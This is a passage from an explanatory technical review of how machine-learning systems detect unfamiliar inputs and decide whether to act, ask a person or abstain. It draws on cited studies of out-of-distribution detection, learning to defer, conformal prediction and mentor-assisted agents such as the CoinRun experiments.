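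Ensembles rely on their copies differing, but copies that have all learned to detect grass will agree about a cow on a beach. Heads trained to disagree are more useful here. They disagree by 0.69 bits about a cow on sand, using the earlier illustrative probabilities of 0.95 and 0.06. They also need less computation, because they share most of the network, whereas M full copies need M times the computation of one.

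### Setting the threshold

Developers can set the threshold using only familiar inputs. For example, they can score 10,000 held-out familiar inputs and set the threshold at the 500th lowest score, or at the 500th highest for distances and disagreement, where high scores are suspicious. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar inputs, as long as their distribution doesn't change.

This procedure fixes the false alarm rate but does not show how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch. To estimate that, developers need examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they have to guess which kinds the system will encounter. They can leave one category out of training and count how often the detector flags it, although the unfamiliar inputs that arrive in deployment may be different.

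Researchers usually compare detectors by a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a higher score means a more familiar input, it is

AUROC = P( score of a random familiar input > score of a random unfamiliar input )

An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so most flags can still be wrong even when it is high.

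### Near and far inputs

Test results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual distinction between far-OOD and near-OOD tests. In a far-OOD test, the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style, as handwritten digits differ from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. In a near-OOD test, the subject or the style is similar. A common example pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which contains the same sort of photographs in other categories.

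Far inputs can be hard to detect. One approach is to train a generative model, which estimates the probability p(x) of a whole input, and flag inputs with a low value. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses cases where this fails. Models trained on pictures of clothing give higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing, and models trained on CIFAR-10 do the same for photographs of house numbers. On these pairs of datasets, the detectors perform worse than chance.

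One explanation is that the models are right. House numbers might have a high probability under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 but lie outside its typical set, the collection of inputs that makes up nearly all of the total probability. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet nearly every real sequence has around 60 heads, because there are so many of those, so a result of all heads would be suspicious. Some researchers therefore recommend flagging inputs outside the typical set.

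Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation for the image datasets. It requires that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution could eventually produce a house number, which seems implausible. If it cannot, house numbers have a true probability of zero under that distribution, and the model's estimate is wrong. They also show that a model can generate good pictures and score well on held-out data but still fail as a detector. Their argument is persuasive for clearly separate datasets, but less so for near-OOD inputs, where in-distribution and out-of-distribution data can overlap.

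### What no detector can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every detector does no better than chance on some unfamiliar inputs. A detector gives each input a single score, and many inputs share the same score. Suppose pictures A and B have the same score and are equally common in training. In deployment, A becomes twice as common and B disappears. The distribution of inputs has changed but the distribution of scores has not, so the detector flags the same fraction of inputs as before. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate at every threshold, as it would if it flagged inputs at random.

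The result covers any method that scores one input at a time, even one that uses the true training distribution. But in the example, both pictures were familiar and only their frequencies changed, which may do no harm. A detector with the true probabilities would catch every input that never occurs in training, because it would flag any input with a probability of zero. Real detectors only have estimates, so a set of completely new pictures can also get ordinary scores. Developers therefore have to state which unfamiliar inputs matter, since improving a detector for some of them can make it worse for others.

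Zhang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, every detector makes some errors, even one that uses the exact training distribution. They also prove that a model with wrong probabilities can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the true probabilities can. If p(x) is the probability of an input under the training distribution and q(x) is its probability among the unfamiliar cases, the best score is the ratio p(x)/q(x). A model that happened to learn this ratio would outperform one that had learned p(x) exactly.

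Fang and colleagues ask when a detector can be learned at all. They call detection learnable if some training method, given only familiar examples, approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, whichever of the allowed unfamiliar inputs arrive. One necessary condition is

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

Here α is the weight given to unfamiliar inputs, R_in and R_out are the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and R_α is the combined error. The condition requires that a single rule can be the best for both groups.

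Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so that 10% of familiar inputs look exactly like half of the unfamiliar ones. A rule that flags these lookalikes wrongly flags 10% of familiar inputs, and a rule that accepts them misses 50% of unfamiliar inputs. If α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar, flagging makes fewer errors only if 0.1(1 − α) < 0.5α, that is, if α is more than 1/6. Familiar examples contain no information about α, so no number of them can show which rule is better.

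Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited capacity that can flag any given input but can also accept infinitely many. For the usual neural networks, detection is learnable in every non-overlapping case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-10 images, so the guarantee is of little use with any realistic amount of data.

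More helpfully, they show that detection is learnable under fairly mild conditions if a minimum distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and that a nearest-neighbour detector is one method that succeeds. Near-OOD detection may be unlearnable because some near inputs overlap with familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the theory to AUROC and again concludes that there might be no method that works in all scenarios.

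### Agents that ask for help in CoinRun

Unlike a classifier, which judges one input at a time, an agent receives a stream of inputs, and the unfamiliar part may be only a few pixels. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on an agent trained in CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. They also trained an expert agent on levels with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help in such a level, the expert chose its action for that step.

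Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help, so that none could score higher just by asking more often. Five methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, including the highest probability, the highest logit and the entropy. With each of the five, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. The five performed about equally well.

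However, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall at the right end, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. The thresholds also suggest that its uncertainty hardly changed in the new levels. Trinh and colleagues set them using scores from the original levels, and a threshold meant to flag 20% of steps there also flagged close to 20% in the new levels. A detector that responded to the misplaced coins would probably have flagged more.

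The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere and measures how far a new input lies from the centre. It barely improved on the action-based methods when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up so little of the picture. It did better on the agent's own features, but the researchers found no link between the requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

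None of these methods beat asking the expert for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than the action-based methods and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because they are spread over the whole level, so the expert can steer the agent before it passes the coin.

To find out whether a better rule was possible, they used the new levels to train two rules for asking, which developers could not normally do. One rule used the raw image as input, and the other used only the first agent's features. With either rule, the system collected far more coins than with any other method, and more than the expert playing alone.

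| What the rule could see | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second rule triggered requests for help near ledges, where many of the coins lay, but it did not respond to the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

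This evidence is indirect, because a rule that does well by asking near ledges might ignore information about the coin even if the features contained it. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to detect whether the coin is present from the features. Still, the inference fits Shah and colleagues' finding that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. If the features do lack information about the coin, no formula applied to them could flag that it is misplaced. The fixed coin position in training, which taught the agent the wrong goal, would also have kept this information out of the features. Varying the position could then improve detection as well as help the agent learn the right goal.

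### Results beyond CoinRun

CoinRun is only one game, and the detectors may have done unusually badly on it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. A method's score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control, averaged over a range of penalty sizes. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for the expert's help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

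Scores based on action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, although Deep SVDD did better in CoinRun. A developer therefore cannot rely on a ranking from one environment when choosing a detector for another.

Danesh and colleagues also had to set thresholds without access to the new tasks or the expert. They trained a weaker agent on a few of the original tasks, used the fully trained agent in place of the expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. This worked well. In most environments, selecting thresholds with full knowledge of the new tasks improved the results only slightly. But they left out environments where they could not build a suitable weaker agent, and the method requires an estimate of how badly the real agent will do on the new tasks.

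Better rules for deciding when to ask for help made more difference. Rules trained directly on the new tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, such rules did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Training an agent to do a task without help apparently does not give it a readily usable signal of when it needs help.

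Plaut describes a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues on CoinRun and Maze. Sophisticated detectors again failed to identify the shift. It worked better to have the agent ask for help after it had spent a while on a level without solving it. This simple rule detects a lack of progress, not an unfamiliar input. It suits tasks that usually take a predictable time and in which late help is still useful. It would not stop a robot from breaking a vase, because the vase would break before the robot asked for help.

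### Whether chat models' probabilities track correctness

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" can be used as the model's confidence in answer B, just as the highest class probability is used for a classifier. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

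Plaut summarises a study of this question in the same agenda. The study found that language models are well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text, but lose this calibration during the later training that turns them into chat assistants. Their probabilities can still be used to predict which answers are correct.

Suppose a chat model is 99% confident in 800 answers, of which 85% are right, and 90% confident in 200 others, of which 60% are right. Both confidence levels are too high, but a threshold of 95% would still flag the less reliable group, which contains 80 of the 200 mistakes. Developers can use such probabilities if they set the threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers instead of taking the numbers literally.

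The study covered multiple-choice questions, and open-ended answers are harder to score. The probability a model gives a sentence depends both on whether the idea is right and on how many other ways there are to phrase it. High confidence in an answer also doesn't mean the model has understood the question. For example, a model could correctly give 99% probability to a release date for the first Harry Potter film in one country when the user meant another.

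### Why false alarms can dominate the workload

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, the service with a million inputs a day receives an estimated 4,000 unfamiliar ones (0.4%). If its detector caught 95% of them and had a false alarm rate of 5%, it would correctly flag 3,800 inputs but also flag 49,800 of the 996,000 familiar ones. Only about 7% of its 53,600 flags would be correct.

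If better training halves the number of unfamiliar inputs, the detector flags 1,900 of them and 49,900 familiar inputs. The total falls by just 3%, to 51,800. In general,

flags = N × [ u × d + (1 − u) × a ]

where N is the number of inputs, u the share that is unfamiliar, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. When u is small, the total is close to N × a, and training that only reduces u has little effect on it.

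| Change | Right flags | False alarms | All flags | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,800 | 49,800 | 53,600 | 200 |
| Better training halves the unfamiliar inputs | 1,900 | 49,900 | 51,800 | 100 |
| Same detector, threshold set for 1% false alarms | About 3,330 | 9,960 | About 13,290 | About 670 |
| Better detector, 95% caught at 1% false alarms | 3,800 | 9,960 | 13,760 | 200 |

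The third row is based on the assumption that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Changing the threshold removes three quarters of the flags without requiring more data, but the detector then misses more than three times as many unfamiliar inputs. Better training halves the misses but hardly changes the workload. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed input does.

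False alarms also change the earlier comparison between asking people and collecting data. At $2 a question, a perfect detector would cost $8,000 a day, but this one costs $107,200. Collecting examples of every missing kind of input would save only $7,200 a day, because the detector, if left on, would still flag 50,000 familiar inputs a day.

The result depends on unfamiliar inputs being rare. With these detection and false alarm rates, correct flags outnumber false ones once more than 5% of inputs are unfamiliar. If a service moved to a new country and found 30% of its inputs unfamiliar, its detector would raise 320,000 flags a day. Halving that share to 15% would cut the number of flags to 185,000. Better training can also reduce false alarms indirectly. If it gives the network features that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly, the developers can choose a threshold with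 a lower false alarm rate and still catch as many unfamiliar inputs.

The imbalance is extreme for the household robot that meets a new kind of situation about once every 27 years. If its detector wrongly flagged 5% of its 100 situations a day, the robot would interrupt its owner five times a day, or about 50,000 times for each situation that was actually new.

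## Choosing whether to act, ask or stop

After detecting an uncertain case, a system still has to decide what to do. It should act on its best guess when asking would do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

### The price of a question

Let p be the system's chance of error on an input, h the chance that a person would get the same input wrong, C the cost of an error and c the cost of asking. Acting costs pC on average, and asking costs c + hC. The system should therefore ask when

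(p − h) × C > c

The rule comes from C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that can decline to answer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of it and describes it as the best possible rule for a model that developers no longer retrain.

Suppose an error costs $200 and asking a person costs $2. If the person is always right, asking is cheaper on average whenever the system's chance of error exceeds 1%. If the person is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold rises to 3%.

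| System's chance of error | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking a perfect person | Cost of asking a person who errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 | $2 | $6 |
| 2% | $4 | $2 | $6 |
| 5% | $10 | $2 | $6 |

The person's chance of error also varies between inputs. A photograph too blurred for the system may also be too blurred for the person, in which case asking doesn't help. Soen and colleagues therefore want systems to defer on ambiguous inputs only where the expert has an advantage. That advantage is often extra information, such as what a doctor can learn by examining the patient. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) by training the classifier and the deferral rule on a loss that combines the classifier's errors and the expert's.

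Asking a person about every flagged input can do more harm than good if the person also makes mistakes. In the service whose detector raises 53,600 flags a day, 3,800 of those flags correctly identify unfamiliar inputs. If the system gets 10% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones wrong, it would make about 878 mistakes on the flagged inputs, or 1.6%. A person who made no mistakes would prevent $175,600 of damage, and the questions would cost $107,200, but a person who erred 2% of the time would make 1,072 mistakes, more than the system would have made alone. The service should ask only about flagged inputs that the system is likely to get wrong.

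A system can also do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a 1990s program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then created one, asked the user or did nothing, depending on which had the best expected result.

For example, suppose an unwanted appointment causes the user 4 units of annoyance, a missed one causes 6 and a question causes 1. If q is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting causes 4(1 − q) units on average and doing nothing causes 6q. Asking is best when q is between 1/6 and 3/4. If a question causes 3 units, asking is never best, because even at q = 0.4, where acting and doing nothing are equally bad, either one causes only 2.4 units on average.

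LookOut could also give a less precise answer. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

### Answering only some inputs

Developers often lack reliable estimates of the harm an error would cause, so they set a target error rate instead. In selective prediction, the system answers only when its estimated risk is below a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the share of inputs it answers, but usually also raises the error rate among its answers.

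Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs and has a 1% chance of error on 600 of them, 5% on 300 and 30% on 100. If it answers everything, it makes 51 mistakes, an error rate of 5.1%. If it declines the hardest 100, the rate falls to 2.3%, and if it answers only the easiest 600, the rate falls to 1%. Real classifiers show the same trade-off between answering more inputs and keeping the error rate low. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment by Geifman and El-Yaniv in which an image classifier answered 60% of ImageNet inputs, and the right label was missing from its top five guesses for only 2% of the inputs it answered.

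A target error rate can conflict with the cost rule. A target of 2.5% would allow the system in the example to answer the 300 inputs with a 5% chance of error. But if an error costs $200 and a question costs $2, the system should ask about those inputs, even if the person it asks is wrong 2% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to tests for language models. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a birthday, where a random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. It proposes penalizing wrong answers. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* describes a version that deducts three points for a mistake. If a model's confidence is p, its expected score from answering is then p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%.

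Selective prediction depends on the system giving the highest risk scores to the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. If the scores in the example had no connection with the chance of error, declining the inputs with the highest scores would leave the error rate at about 5.1%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that this connection weakens under distribution shift. As the researchers corrupted photographs more heavily, the classifiers made more of their mistakes with high confidence and fell further behind an ideal system that declined exactly the inputs it would get wrong.

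### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a range or a set of labels, and guarantees how often it will contain the truth. Suppose a model predicts the strength of concrete, and engineers have 999 test specimens that they did not use in training. They sort the model's errors on these specimens by size. If the 950th smallest error is 4 units and the model predicts 50 for a new specimen, the method returns the range from 46 to 54.

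The guarantee follows from a ranking argument similar to the one behind the Good-Turing estimate. If the new specimen is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces wide ranges.

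When the method predicts a set of labels instead of numbers, a system can use the set to decide when to ask. It answers if the set contains only "4" and asks a person if the set contains both "4" and "9". But the 95% is an average over all inputs, so the sets can be less reliable for rare groups.

Under distribution shift, the new specimen is no longer exchangeable with the 999 earlier ones. If it is older than all of them and the model does badly on old concrete, its error will probably rank near the top. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoolojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured the effect on seven engineering datasets, with methods that aimed to include the true value 95% of the time. On new data from the training distribution, the conformal methods included it at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. The study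 also tested 12 methods on much harder shifts, such as concrete older than any in training or a type of engine fault that the model had never seen. The 11 methods that always gave a range included the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

The twelfth, weighted conformal prediction, weights each calibration error by how much more common such inputs are in deployment than in training. If cold days make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of deployment, each cold day counts five times. When the new input's own weight exceeds 5% of the total, the method cannot give a finite range at the 95% level, so it abstains. Its ranges included the true value for close to 95% of the inputs it answered, but it abstained on 85% of the inputs under hard shift. On the concrete data it answered very few inputs, and its ranges included the true strength for only 67% of those.

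Abstaining on most inputs is reasonable when the calibration data contain nothing like them, but someone else must then handle those inputs. The weights also correct only for changes in the input distribution. If the right answer to a familiar input has changed, the method cannot detect it.

According to *Certify or Refuse* (2026), developers can guarantee a system's error rate under distribution shift only if they have unlabelled inputs from the new setting and assume that the right answers have not changed and that no input has become more than B times as common as it was in training. The second assumption rules out inputs that never occurred in training, since no finite B would cover them. The paper does not count as a success a system that passes every input to a person, even though such a system makes no errors of its own.

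### When help is slow or stopping is dangerous

The cost rule assumes that someone answers in time. If they might not, the system needs a default, and the best choice depends on how much harm that default would do.

Suppose again that acting has a 5% chance of causing a $200 error, an average cost of $10. Asking a person costs $2, and the answer is always right but arrives in time only half the time. The table shows the average cost of four strategies when the fallback is cheap, moderately priced or expensive.

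| Strategy | Fallback costs $1 | Fallback costs $10 | Fallback costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Fall back at once | $1 | $10 | $30 |
| Ask, then fall back if nobody answers | $2.50 | $7 | $17 |
| Ask, then act if nobody answers | $7 | $7 | $7 |

The system should ask if the fallback is expensive, and follow its best guess if no answer comes. If the fallback is cheap, asking wastes money. If only one answer in ten arrived in time, asking and then acting would cost $11, which is more than acting at once. These figures leave out the cost of delay. If each minute of delay costs $1, even an answer that is sure to come is worth waiting for only if it comes within eight minutes.

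A classifier that sorts photographs can abstain with little harm, because an unlabelled photograph can wait. An agent in the physical world cannot always stop safely. A kitchen robot carrying a pan of hot oil could still spill it after stopping, so it may need to take several steps, such as setting the pan down and turning off the stove, before it can wait for help. Developers have to train and test this kind of fallback, including in unfamiliar conditions, because that is when the robot will use it.

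The timing of the question also matters, because the robot can ask with little downside before it lifts the pan but only at some risk afterwards. An agent that recognises it is about to give up its safe fallback should therefore ask at a lower level of doubt than usual.

### Turning requests into training data

When a person answers a question, the answer settles the current case and also gives the system a labeled example from deployment. The cost rule leaves out the second benefit. Suppose the system has a 0.5% chance of making a $200 error, so a $2 question would prevent only $1 of expected damage. If the answer also settles ten later inputs of the same kind, it prevents $11 of expected damage and the question is well worth asking. A system should therefore ask more readily at first than later.

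In *AHA* (2024), Bai, Zhang and Nowak tested how much a few hundred labels can achieve. Their classifier had learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It then received a mixture of ordinary photographs, corrupted versions of them, and pictures outside its categories, such as textures or house numbers. A person labelled each selected picture with its category or as belonging to none.

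Averaged over five such mixtures, accuracy on the corrupted photographs rose to 90.00%, from 84.95% for the best earlier method, which used no human labels. With the detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the share of foreign pictures it accepted fell from 19.33% to 3.54%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

Labelling the 500 pictures that looked most unfamiliar was inefficient when the foreign pictures were textures, because 413 of the 500 were textures that the detector already rated as unfamiliar. Bai and colleagues instead searched for the score at which foreign pictures became as common as pictures with a valid category, and labelled examples on both sides of it. The system then accepted 4.69% of foreign pictures, compared with 8.47% when the most unfamiliar pictures were labelled. The pictures a system most needs help with can therefore differ from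 those whose labels would improve it most.

The tests used new pictures from the same foreign collections that had supplied the labels. They show that a detector can quickly learn to recognise a kind of unfamiliar input once it begins to arrive, but they don't show that the detector will recognise the next kind. The test mixtures also contained far more unfamiliar pictures than many services would receive.

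Requests for help also give a biased sample because, like the questions in active learning, they miss the system's confident mistakes. Asking about a small random share of inputs corrects this. Retraining can damage behaviour that used to be correct. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a system that adopts an update only if it improves accuracy in the new conditions without reducing it in the earlier ones.

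If each answer covers only one kind of input, a system's requests for help decline only as fast as the missing mass, which is the probability that the next input is of a kind it hasn't seen. Requests can decline much faster when one answer rules out a wrong hypothesis about many kinds of input.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning in which, for each input, the learner either gives an answer or returns "I don't know" and receives the right one. The probability that any of its answers is off by more than ε must be at most a small number δ, and the number of times it returns "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit. These requirements must hold even if an opponent chooses the inputs, so the guarantee does not require deployment to resemble training.

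In the simplest method, the learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the replies it has received so far. If all the rules agree about an input, the learner answers. If they disagree, it asks, and the reply eliminates at least one rule. A learner that starts with m rules can ask at most m − 1 questions.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, a peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 10 patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the method needs at most 89 answers. An owner who memorised the result for every possible group might need 1,024 answers.

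A learner of this kind can also answer correctly about inputs it has never seen. In another of their examples, an agent receives a penalty for each road it takes, equal to a weighted sum of the road's three features. The penalty was 3 for a road with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for a road with features (1, 0, 0). The penalty for a road with features (0, 1, 1) must be 2, because its features equal the first road's minus the second's. The penalty for a road with features (0, 0, 1) is still undetermined, so the agent has to try that road or ask. A detector that measured only novelty would treat the last two roads alike.

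Forbidding mistakes can greatly increase the number of questions a learner must ask. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when certain conditions from a list of n all hold, and the learner does not know which ones. A learner that may guess "no" when in doubt makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may have to ask a number of questions that grows as 2^(n/2). For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with on the order of a million questions. Noise increases the number further. By the paper's formula, learning a single probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to 738 answers.

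The theory also assumes that the list of candidate rules includes the right one from the start. Training a neural network's heads to disagree applies the same principle, but with a few candidates instead of a complete list, so all the heads can give the same wrong answer.

### A theorem about asking a mentor

A theory that forbids all mistakes cannot distinguish tolerable mistakes from intolerable ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a car crash.

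The agent works for T steps. At each step it receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own, where each overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. The agent never observes these probabilities, since a step that ended well may still have been dangerous, so it learns only from the mentor.

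The goal is demanding because the probabilities of surviving each step multiply. If each step carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 37%. To keep the total risk small, the average risk per step must shrink faster than the run grows.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two inputs, and m(x) and m(x′) are the mentor's actions for them, then

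| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a fixed number. In other words, advice given for a similar situation is nearly as safe as advice for the current one, and the added risk grows at most in proportion to the difference. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, borrowed advice adds a risk of at most 1 in 1,000.

They show that this assumption is not enough. For any agent whose share of steps spent asking questions falls toward zero, there are problems on which its expected regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. On these problems, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

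The proof divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections and sets the right action in each by an independent coin toss, so advice about one section gives no information about the next. The wrong action is harmless at a section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, within the limit that L sets.

Suppose L = 1, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are 10,000 sections. Over a million steps, the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks none in at least 90% of the sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrongly about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

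This is a worst case, and few real tasks have right actions that switch at random between neighbouring situations. The positive result assumes that the mentor's choices follow some learnable pattern, and it requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. One version requires that class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each input.

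For example, the class of all policies of the form "stop the machine above a certain temperature" has VC dimension 1. This is because at any one temperature, some of these policies stop the machine and others let it run, but none stops it at 60 degrees and lets it run at 70. In the proof with the sections, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

This version also requires that no region receive more than 1/σ times the probability it would have if inputs were spread evenly. Otherwise an opponent could keep choosing temperatures right next to the unknown limit. The other version lets an opponent choose any inputs, but requires the policies to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The temperature policies don't meet this requirement because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

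Under either set of conditions, both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero as the run gets longer. The algorithm that achieves this has two parts:

- It gives every candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps, and reduces the weight of policies that disagreed with the mentor. It normally follows a policy picked at random according to the weights.
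- Before it acts, it looks for an earlier input on which the mentor chose the action it now proposes. If none is close enough, it asks.

The random questions limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the check for similar cases limits how dangerous each departure can be.

For inputs described by n measurements, the regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a question at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. Halving the upper limit on the share of questions takes a run 64 times as long with one measurement, and about 4.4 trillion times as long with ten. An agent may do much better than these limits on an easy problem, but for complex inputs the theorem guarantees self-sufficiency only after more steps than any system will take.

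*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change what they face next. There the agent must earn reward as well as stay safe, and it may never meet the same situation twice. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and then acts independently, so an agent that has driven into a ditch gets no credit for acting well from there. Under similar conditions, the agent's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help still go to zero.

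### When a deployed system meets the conditions

The mentor must be available at every step, answer before the agent acts, and almost always be safe. A process controller with an operator on shift may meet these conditions, but an agent that has to react within a second does not. Because regret is measured against the mentor, an agent that imitates a careless mentor can have zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no safe mentor.

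The theorem also requires that similar inputs permit similar actions and that the agent can tell which inputs are similar. The 2025 paper discusses spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description of the inputs would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know that description, but it needs a measure of distance that agrees with it. The CoinRun agent would have lacked such a measure, because its features apparently did not represent the coin. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent already has the detector that researchers have found hard to build.

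The requirement of a known, learnable class is plausible when the mentor follows a simple procedure, such as keeping a few readings within limits, but much harder to verify when the mentor relies on broad human judgement. The algorithm also has to track many candidates. With a VC dimension of 10 and an approximation error of 1%, the bound on their number is about 10^36, so the algorithm shows what is possible in principle, but developers could not run it on a complex task.

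Finally, the mentor's policy must stay fixed. If a new law or a new owner changes what the mentor would do, the old advice may be wrong even for inputs that look familiar. The inputs may change, but the limit on the number of questions grows with the nth power of their spread. If new inputs keep arriving further from all earlier ones, the questions may not become less frequent.

A controller with a few sensors, a stable task and an attentive operator comes closest to meeting all these requirements. A general-purpose assistant is far from meeting them, so its developers should budget for continuing human help unless the system can operate safely without it.

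### Learning with a safe fallback and no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a fallback. At each step the agent either commits, following a policy that works well on familiar inputs, or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero reward and teaches the agent nothing. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs give similar rewards, and committing is worthwhile at a central point that represents the training data.

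The algorithm draws a trusted region around that point and divides it into small cells. Inside the region, the agent commits and records the results, and it stops committing in a cell once the evidence shows the policy does harm there. Outside the region, it always abstains. The radius of the region is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, so it only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, when a run grows from a thousand steps to a million.

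If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step, including rewards missed by abstaining, goes to zero. The agent still makes mistakes inside the region, but the limit on the region's size keeps any single mistake from being ruinous.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that some such caution is necessary. For certain distributions with very extreme inputs, an agent that always commits on its first step has an infinite expected loss. But if every input lies far from the training data, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because the agent cannot safely find out whether committing would help. Without a mentor to tell it, the agent gives up whatever it might have gained on distant inputs, and it gives up more when such inputs are more frequent.

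The guarantee also requires abstaining to be safe for every input. This is realistic for a program that can leave an email unanswered or a trade unmade. But doing nothing is itself risky for the robot with the hot oil, so the result does not apply until its designers give it a safe fallback, such as a safe place to put the pan.

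## Clarifying instructions given to language-model agents

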